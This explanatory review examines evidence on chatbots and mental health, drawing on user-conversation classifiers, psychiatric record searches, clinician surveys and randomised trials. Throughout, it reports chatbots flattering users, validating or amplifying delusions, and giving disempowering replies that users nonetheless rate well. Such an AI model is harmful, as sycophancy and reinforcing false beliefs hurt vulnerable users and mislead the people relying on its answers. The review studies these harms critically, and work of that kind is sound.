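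The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall without any conversation becoming safer. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion, but for the same reason, this holds only if its users resemble Claude's.

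### A rising trend and favourable ratings

To study trends, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic stores these for longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

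The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models alone probably don't explain it. Rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase either.

A change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, and 500 of the others are complaints about basic errors. If a better model eliminates 400 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 50. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. The observed share could still have risen if users have become more willing to discuss personal matters or if more of them are vulnerable.

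Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A company that relied on complaints to find harm would tend to miss delusions, because the people affected often don't think anything has gone wrong.

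Such ratings could also make future models worse if developers train on them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training in place of human raters. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected those that the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way had little effect on how often they were disempowering, even though users seem to like such replies.

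### How the definition changes the count

The largest differences between published figures often come from what researchers count. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* by applying two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations.

The strict definition covered only conversations in which a real person was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem. There were 1,317 of these, or 0.21%. The broad definition covered any conversation with mental health content, however minor. There were 30,394 of these, or 4.90%. A novelist's request for help with a depressed character could meet the broad definition but not the strict one.

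The broad figure is also uncertain because the classifier wrongly flags some conversations. Two people labelled a random sample of 370 conversations, and a third settled disagreements. Measured against their labels, the classifier identified 87% of mental health conversations and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. But wrongly flagging 5% of 620,699 conversations would produce about 31,000 false flags, slightly more than the 30,394 conversations that the broad definition covered. If the 95% applies to that definition, either the classifier was more accurate on the full collection than on the sample, or almost all of its flags were wrong. The first is more likely, since a sample of 370 can give only a rough error rate. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 3% of conversations, about 60% of its flags would be mistakes.

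The collection contains only conversations users chose to make public, as epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) points out. People are probably less willing to share their most distressing conversations, so neither percentage is a good estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

Other counts use even broader categories. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, while Anthropic found that about 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. According to an internal OpenAI document reported by The New York Times in November 2026, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems (summarised in Faisal (2026), *15% of ChatGPT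 Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). Personal use may have grown since Chatterji's study ended in July 2025, but the categories are too different to measure any increase.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting separate counts for crises, requests for help with a clinical problem, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations. This would make it harder to mistake a teenager's complaint about a friend for a psychiatric emergency, or to hide an increase in emergencies within a much larger total.

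### Before and after the conversation

Like any prevalence figures, OpenAI's weekly estimates mix people who were already ill with people who became ill while using ChatGPT. The company could partly separate the two groups by checking whether the first signs of illness in a user's chats came before or after a rise in use. However, the illness may have begun before it showed in the chats.

The counts also don't show what happened after the conversation, and an apparent improvement during it can mislead. In an earlier study of coaching, counselling and companionship conversations, Anthropic found that users' tone usually became more positive, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That may be right for most people, but someone becoming manic would also sound increasingly positive.

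### Trend data and privacy

OpenAI published its October 2025 estimates without figures for earlier months. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, objected that readers couldn't tell whether anything had improved. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a version of his New York Times essay, he asked for regular, perhaps quarterly, reports on mental health risks, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist and researcher at Stanford, also wants more data from AI companies so lawmakers can make better-informed decisions, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*.

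Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months to a year. In August 2026, McBain and colleagues were still citing the October 2025 estimate. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that tests of GPT-5.5 Instant showed a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases, but this result doesn't show whether more or fewer users are in distress.

OpenAI warns that changes to its methods may make future percentages impossible to compare with past ones, so new figures alone might not reveal a trend. The company could measure the effect of each change by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations. If the new classifier flagged 20% more users in that sample, readers would know how much of any increase came from the new method.

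Companies could report more without identifying anyone by publishing percentages for the whole user base. This matters because the main objection to more reporting is privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some might stop if they thought a stranger would read them. OpenAI already publishes aggregated trends in general use, as in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Companies also already scan conversations for signs of risk. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. Its December 2025 account of the system gives test results but not how often the banner appears (Anthropic). That number would need careful interpretation, since fictional scenarios about suicide can also trigger the banner.

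The harder privacy problems are checking the classifier and following users over time. Clio lets researchers study conversations without reading them, but Sharma and colleagues found that its summaries weren't always faithful to the originals. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't see whether a user who seemed deluded in one conversation had recovered by a later one.

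## Searches of psychiatric records

A chatbot company can analyze its users' messages, but it rarely learns what happens to those users afterward. Psychiatric hospitals treat some of them, and staff write a note after almost every contact with a patient. Researchers can search millions of these notes for words such as "ChatGPT", read the matches, and judge what part, if any, a chatbot played in each patient's illness.

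Unlike lawsuits or case reports, hospital records show how many patients were treated in total, so researchers can calculate the share with a recorded case. The researchers also include every matching note, not only the cases a doctor thought worth publishing. But they can find only what someone wrote down, and a nurse who hears that a patient talks to a chatbot every night may see no reason to record it.

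### The Danish search

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots could feed delusions, led the earlier of two such studies, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica, 2026). He, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen looked for reports "compatible with" harm from chatbots to find out whether such cases exist, not how common they are.

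Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a search of records from the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. The search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

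The researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. In six cases, suicidal thoughts seemed to have worsened or the patient had asked a chatbot about ways to self-harm, although asking alone doesn't show that the reply caused harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on counting calories. A few others became more manic or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

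The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. These totals can't show whether chatbots do psychiatric patients more harm than good, because staff write mainly about problems. A patient who asks a chatbot about side effects and feels reassured may never mention it.

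A computer searched the records of 54,000 patients, but the researchers read notes on only 126 of them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, misleadingly presents the work as a study of 54,000 patients. It also says that chatbot use has "directly led" to worse illness and even suicides, although the researchers emphasise in Aarhus University's *New research* that they have not documented a direct causal link. Østergaard argues there that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as a precaution, but the 38 patients might have deteriorated without using chatbots.

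### The Vanderbilt search

The second study began because clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues searched notes on 215,712 people who received mental health care there between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

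They sorted these patients into three groups. In the first, labelled "AI psychosis", chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. In the second, AI featured in the patients' delusions, but the notes recorded no chatbot use. Patients in the third had used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes.

| | AI psychosis | AI only in the delusion | Neutral use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
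| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |

Separating out the second group is useful because a patient who believes that an AI controls his thoughts may never have used a chatbot. Without this distinction, the study would have counted twice as many cases. But some of the 28 patients in this second group may have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

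First episodes were significantly more common in the AI psychosis group than in either of the others. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that offers them. This is plausible, and it suggests that the illness may come first and lead to the chatbot use.

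Hospital note-taking could produce the same pattern. When someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, staff try to find out what changed in the preceding weeks, and a new chatbot habit is an obvious thing to record. A patient who has had schizophrenia for 15 years gets fewer such questions but has many routine appointments at which harmless uses of ChatGPT, such as finding recipes, might come up. The study also doesn't report how many of Vanderbilt's patients overall were in a first episode, so nobody can calculate how often chatbots worsen a first episode compared with a later one.

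Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode of psychosis must have had one. At least five of the 17 had also been in a psychiatric hospital before. Unless these figures include treatment for the episode itself, most of the 17 had some psychiatric history before their first psychotic episode.

The researchers also assigned each case to one of the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst of new illness in three. One case fitted none of the roles. They classed no chatbot as a coauthor, but the raters had no transcripts, and that role would be hard to recognise without them. The term "AI-induced psychosis", which Psychiatric News uses for the whole group, suits at most the three catalyst cases.

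### Cases after the release of GPT-4o

Staff documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues stressed that most patients fell ill after the release of "the more sycophantic GPT-4o". In the published version, they still point out the timing but add that their study design can't establish causation.

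The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to these cases. The model came out about 17 months into the 40-month period that the search covered. If cases had appeared at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after its release, but 24 did. Staff therefore recorded roughly four and a half times as many cases per month after the release as before it.

Growth in chatbot use could explain most of that increase. If patients used chatbots four times as much on average in the later period, 23 or 24 of the 28 cases would fall in that period even if GPT-4o were no more dangerous than its predecessors. Nobody measured use among Vanderbilt's patients, but it was growing among the public. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, cites a 2025 report of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, and there were 800 million by October 2025.

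Clinicians were also becoming more aware of the problem. The best-known cases reached the press in August 2025, and the search continued for eight months after that. A psychiatrist who had read about Allan Brooks would be more likely to ask a patient about ChatGPT and record the answer than one who saw a similar patient in early 2023. According to Aarhus University, Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in Danish notes about harmful chatbot use.

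Many of the later cases may not have involved GPT-4o. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, and GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. The tests with simulated users and replayed conversations are much better evidence that GPT-4o handled delusions badly, because they compared GPT-4o with other models under the same conditions.

### Why the rates can't be compared

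Dividing cases by patients gives 0.013% for Vanderbilt and 0.07% for Denmark. The Danish figure happens to equal OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania, but the three percentages measure different things.

| | Who was counted | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 0.013% | 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to worsen | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months |
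| Denmark, 0.07% | 38 patients with any apparent harm from a chatbot | About 54,000 psychiatric patients | 34 months |
| OpenAI, 0.07% | Users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT's active users | One week |

The two hospital figures are closer when they cover similar harms. Only 11 of the 54,000 Danish patients (0.02%) had worsened delusions. Vanderbilt's researchers would have missed many of the other 27 Danish cases, because they excluded anyone without a psychotic disorder. The remaining difference is too small to interpret, since a hospital that mostly treats anxiety will have a lower rate of psychosis than one that mostly treats severe illness, regardless of chatbot use.

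Bergson and colleagues go further and write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, which are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Their figure is close to the 0.01%, but that is a share of messages, and one person can send hundreds of messages in a week. The 0.07% is more comparable because it is a share of people, but it is more than five times Vanderbilt's 0.013%.

They also describe their rate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. Only patients with that diagnosis could be among the 28 cases, but the denominator of 215,712 includes everyone who received mental health care. It should instead be the number of patients with psychosis. If they made up one in 20 of the total, for example, the rate would be about 0.26%, or 20 times the published figure.

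People in psychiatric care are much more likely than the average ChatGPT user to be psychotic, so signs of psychosis should be more common among them, and even a close match with OpenAI's rate would be odd. Suppose a third of Vanderbilt's patients used ChatGPT in a given week and showed these signs no more often than other users. At OpenAI's rate, about 50 patients would show them in that one week, but the researchers found 28 in more than three years.

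The two estimates neither contradict nor confirm each other, because OpenAI's includes illness unrelated to ChatGPT, while Vanderbilt's leaves out every case that clinicians didn't notice.

### Missed cases and mistaken ones

Both hospitals probably missed most of the relevant cases. In Denmark, only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, and far more must have used one by the middle of 2025. Doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbot use, as Petrova explains, so a case usually entered the records only if the patient brought it up. The search terms were also narrow, and a note that mentioned only Gemini, for instance, would not have matched.

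Patients who think a chatbot has revealed a secret truth may not mention the chatbot to a doctor, either because it seems irrelevant to the appointment or because they don't trust the doctor with the secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, learned from relatives that some of his patients had used AI to develop a theory before they lost touch with reality. People who recover without treatment, as Brooks did from his delusion, or who die before reaching a psychiatrist, don't appear in these records.

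Other errors inflate the count. A mother who has read about AI psychosis may tell the emergency doctor that ChatGPT made her son ill. The doctor writes this down, and a researcher later reads it as a clinical observation, though nobody has seen the conversations. Patients can pick up the same explanation from the news, and some may prefer it to a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

The researchers' judgements add some uncertainty. At Vanderbilt, raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications of patients' AI use, and a third person settled the rest. With only 28 cases, moving four patients from one group to another would change the rate by a seventh. The choice of hospital may matter more, because Vanderbilt's clinicians searched their records after they had already noticed such patients, and a hospital chosen for that reason will tend to have a higher rate than one chosen at random.

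The total number of patients harmed by chatbots is probably higher than either study found, because so few clinicians asked about chatbot use. But some of the patients the studies counted would probably have become just as ill without a chatbot, and researchers can't tell which ones from the notes.

### Clinicians' own counts

Journalists and professional bodies have also asked clinicians directly. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times, which published the results in January 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises the accounts as overwhelmingly negative, though some clinicians said chatbots gave patients a way to practise skills or a nonjudgmental sounding board.

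One forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the previous year. In two of them, chatbot use had intensified delusions before the alleged crimes. This is one of the few counts with a denominator, but people facing such charges are very different from ordinary users and even from other patients.

Some of the newspaper's cases also appear elsewhere, so adding up the cases from the newspaper inquiry, the hospital study and the case reports would count some people more than once. A Vanderbilt psychologist described seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with chatbots, and some or all of them may be among the 28 in Vanderbilt's records. A psychiatrist's account of a health worker and her dead brother closely matches the case of Ms. A, which Pierre and colleagues reported.

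The inquiry also can't show how many clinicians have seen no such cases, since those clinicians would have had little reason to talk to a reporter. John Torous, for one, never saw the wave of patients he had expected.

A survey can include clinicians with nothing to report, but only if they respond. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to complete a survey, and 1,242 took part. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a completion rate of 6.3%. Psychologists who had seen something alarming may have been more willing to respond.

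Of the respondents whose patients used chatbots for therapy or companionship, 36% had patients who were becoming dependent on the chatbots, and 15% had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. However, validation could be harmful if the chatbot was validating a delusion.

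Scientific American gives the 36% and 15% as shares of psychologists, not of patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each have 20 patients who use chatbots, and 15 of them have one patient each with distorted thinking. The survey result would be 15%, but only 15 of the 2,000 patients, or 0.75%, would be affected. The true share of patients affected could be higher or lower, because the published results don't include the number of patients.

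A smaller survey shows how much results depend on the question. In early 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms were influenced by chatbots, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes the same 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. By that description, a psychiatrist would count as a yes if a close colleague had a patient who used ChatGPT for breathing exercises.

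## Surveys and randomised trials of chatbot users

Hospital records and clinicians' accounts cover only people who have reached a professional. To learn about everyone else, researchers can ask people how they use chatbots and how they feel, or assign volunteers to use a chatbot and measure what changes.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for RAND, using panels that recruit households at random. In February and March 2025, 13.1% of respondents, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, said they had asked generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of all those who had sought such advice, nearly two-thirds did so at least monthly, and 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

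Only 147 respondents were 18 or over, so the true figure for that age group could easily be between 15% and 29%. The team estimates that 5.4 million young Americans use AI this way, more than 3 million of them in the older group, so most of the national total depends on those 147 people. For respondents under 18, the published percentages imply a rate of about 8%. The question also covers many everyday worries, such as a 13-year-old's nerves about a maths test.

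Survey estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional or mental health support vary widely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial, and 8% said they used AI at least weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, 35.2% used AI weekly for mental health support, and 5.5% regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with it. The American sample was younger and came from a commercial online panel, whose members may use AI more than most people. The two surveys also asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that Americans are four times as likely to confide in chatbots.

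Patients are a more important group for estimating harm. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed new psychotherapy outpatients at a university hospital in Essen over six months. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful.

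A patient might answer "unhelpful" because the chatbot only repeated a helpline number, so that answer isn't necessarily a report of harm. The clinic also couldn't survey people who felt so much better after talking to a chatbot that they never made an appointment, or people who became too ill for outpatient care. Only five of the 812 had a psychotic disorder, so the study provides almost no evidence about delusions.

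### Measuring use and symptoms once

Many surveys ask about chatbot use and symptoms in the same questionnaire. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these. In spring 2025, 20,847 people reported how often they used AI and completed a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Among daily AI users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of the rest. After adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of scoring that high.

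The differences in average scores were small. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use itself caused depression, the heaviest users should probably have scored worst, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out that their true average was the worst. According to the paper's summary, the link was strongest "particularly among younger users", but the results show no significant link at ages 18 to 24 and the strongest link at ages 45 to 64.

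In the same survey, 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of everyone else. The odds ratio before adjustment is about 1.35 whether we compare depression rates by AI use or AI use by depression, because both comparisons use the same four groups of people. A survey that measures both things once therefore can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit either explanation equally well, or neither.

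The Essen clinic results illustrate confounding. Patients with eating disorders had 1.68 times the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health, but they tended to be younger, and younger patients used chatbots more. Once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses, the odds ratio fell to 0.99, which indicates almost no association. Perlis and colleagues could also adjust for age, but they had no record of earlier psychiatric illness, which could easily affect both depression and AI use.

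What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. In the American survey, personal use was associated with slightly higher depression scores, while use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and overall use. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for programming, and the link with programming was stronger. Programming with a chatbot is unlikely to be more harmful than confiding in one. More likely, students who write code differ from other students in some way, and a similar difference could also explain the companionship result.

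The best survey evidence on psychosis has the same problem. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. High scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried AI, but among those who had, 22.0% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the high scorers agreed with each statement describing a delusion-like experience involving AI, such as using it to reinforce a paranoid belief.

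Some of that agreement comes from the measure itself, because a questionnaire about unusual beliefs will pick out people who also report unusual beliefs about AI. The frequency result is more useful because it suggests that confounding or reverse causation could link heavy use with psychosis even if chatbots were harmless.

### Following the same people over time

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in mood. The best so far is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). It surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

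The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict a decline, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier, but they describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness is the weaker of the two, because the effect appears only with the one-question measure.

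A panel study can establish the order of events but can't rule out confounding. A divorce, for example, might lead first to more chatbot use and a few months later to loneliness.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and did so again about a year later. Initial use of the app had no significant direct link to later well-being. The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being. That conclusion rests on the second survey, in which heavier users reported lower well-being and less time with other people. Because the researchers measured all three at the same time, the order of events is unclear, as in Perlis's survey. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and users who had lost interest in the app or were doing badly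 may have been less likely to reply.

### Counting cases among acquaintances

Neither kind of survey is much use for counting psychotic episodes, because they are rare and the people having them may not recognise them. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2025 survey that instead asked readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" covered family, co-workers and the reader's 100 closest friends. Readers agreed to take the survey before they knew its subject, which should have stopped people with relevant experiences from being especially likely to respond.

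About 1.7% of the 4,156 respondents said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each person had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends, which gives

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, and 77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000.

Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as roughly a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

The 150 is a guess, and the estimated rate is inversely proportional to it. The rate would be 1 in 1,600 if respondents knew only 30 people well enough to notice a psychotic episode, and 1 in 16,000 if they were thinking of 300 people. Alexander checked the method by asking respondents how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied 1.2% for Michaels, against a true figure of 1.3%, and 0.3% for twins, against 0.4%.

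Despite these checks, the estimate could still be wrong in either direction, because psychosis differs from being called Michael in two ways. Friends can hide an illness, which would make the estimate too low. A psychotic episode is also more memorable than a name, so a respondent might count a former colleague who had one, even if that person wouldn't otherwise be among their 100 friends. This would make the estimate too high.

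Alexander could classify 66 of the cases from respondents' descriptions, and 6 of those didn't sound psychotic. Of the other 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic or bipolar illness, 19 had other risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had taken up odd ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. Only 6 seemed to have become fully psychotic with no known history. Counting only these 6, he estimated a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

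With only six cases, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 280,000. Respondents may also not have known about a friend's earlier breakdown. Even a perfect count wouldn't show that chatbots caused these cases, because new psychotic illness of all kinds is considerably more common than 1 in 100,000 a year. On the other hand, excluding the 19 people who were already ill could understate the harm, since a chatbot may have made their illness much worse. Alexander offered his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the data can't support anything more precise.

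### When chance decides who uses what

A randomised trial deals with confounding and reverse causation by assigning participants' chatbot use at random. In a large enough trial, the groups will start with similar levels of loneliness, illness and sleeplessness, so a difference at the end probably comes from the assigned chatbot.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

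The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. It also reports that people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. But the Media Lab's page for the paper has a different abstract for the same trial, which reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

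Some of the differences in the March analysis may come from its method, which compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. Assignment affected that time, with text users averaging 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaging 6.16. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for the engaging voice but unusually long for text. If people who are becoming lonelier chat for longer, the analysis matched unusually lonely text users with ordinary voice users, which would make the voice look beneficial even if it had no effect.

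In both versions, people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. This is the trial's most striking result, but the amount of use wasn't randomised. Participants chose it themselves, from about 1 minute a day to nearly 28, so the finding has the same weaknesses as one from a survey. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether it would have fallen anyway.

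Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial with the 2,028 UK adults from their survey. Participants talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made these versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity, so that its manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either emotional matters or British politics.

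People who had the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than those who had the colder ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. Their emotional health was no different. The margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial is good evidence that a month of brief chats with a warmer chatbot makes little difference to the average person's emotional health.

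People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, people who discussed emotional matters were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned between the studies, but it suggests that emotional conversations neither helped nor directly harmed emotional health.

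The researchers also estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They regard this as an early sign of dependency. However, the pattern was found in weekly ratings and 23% of all participants showed it, so it can't be equated with the attachments that bring people to a clinic.

### Evidence of benefit

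Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely straight after talking to a chatbot. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than people who hadn't used one. Longer trials are less encouraging. Kirk's participants also felt better after talking to the warmer versions, but the effect shrank over the month. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness over time, but chatting with a supportive chatbot did not.

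The strongest result for a therapy chatbot comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users improved more on all three kinds of symptoms, as Psychiatric News reported in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

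According to Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), staff also watched for problems and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because Therabot had replied inappropriately, for instance by giving medical advice. About half of the 210 participants had the chatbot, so there was roughly one intervention for every four users, although some people may have needed several. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with staff who stepped in when problems arose, a protection that someone using ChatGPT as a therapist at home doesn't have.

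People on a waiting list get nothing, so doing better than them doesn't show that a chatbot is better than other forms of self-help. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), from the company Limbic, gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic's chatbot app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, the app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and used it for 3.8 times as long, but their symptoms improved no more.

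Adverse events were about equally common in the two groups, and none was serious. With no serious events among 322 app users, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, by the rule of three. The trial also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, who are the most likely to have a serious event.

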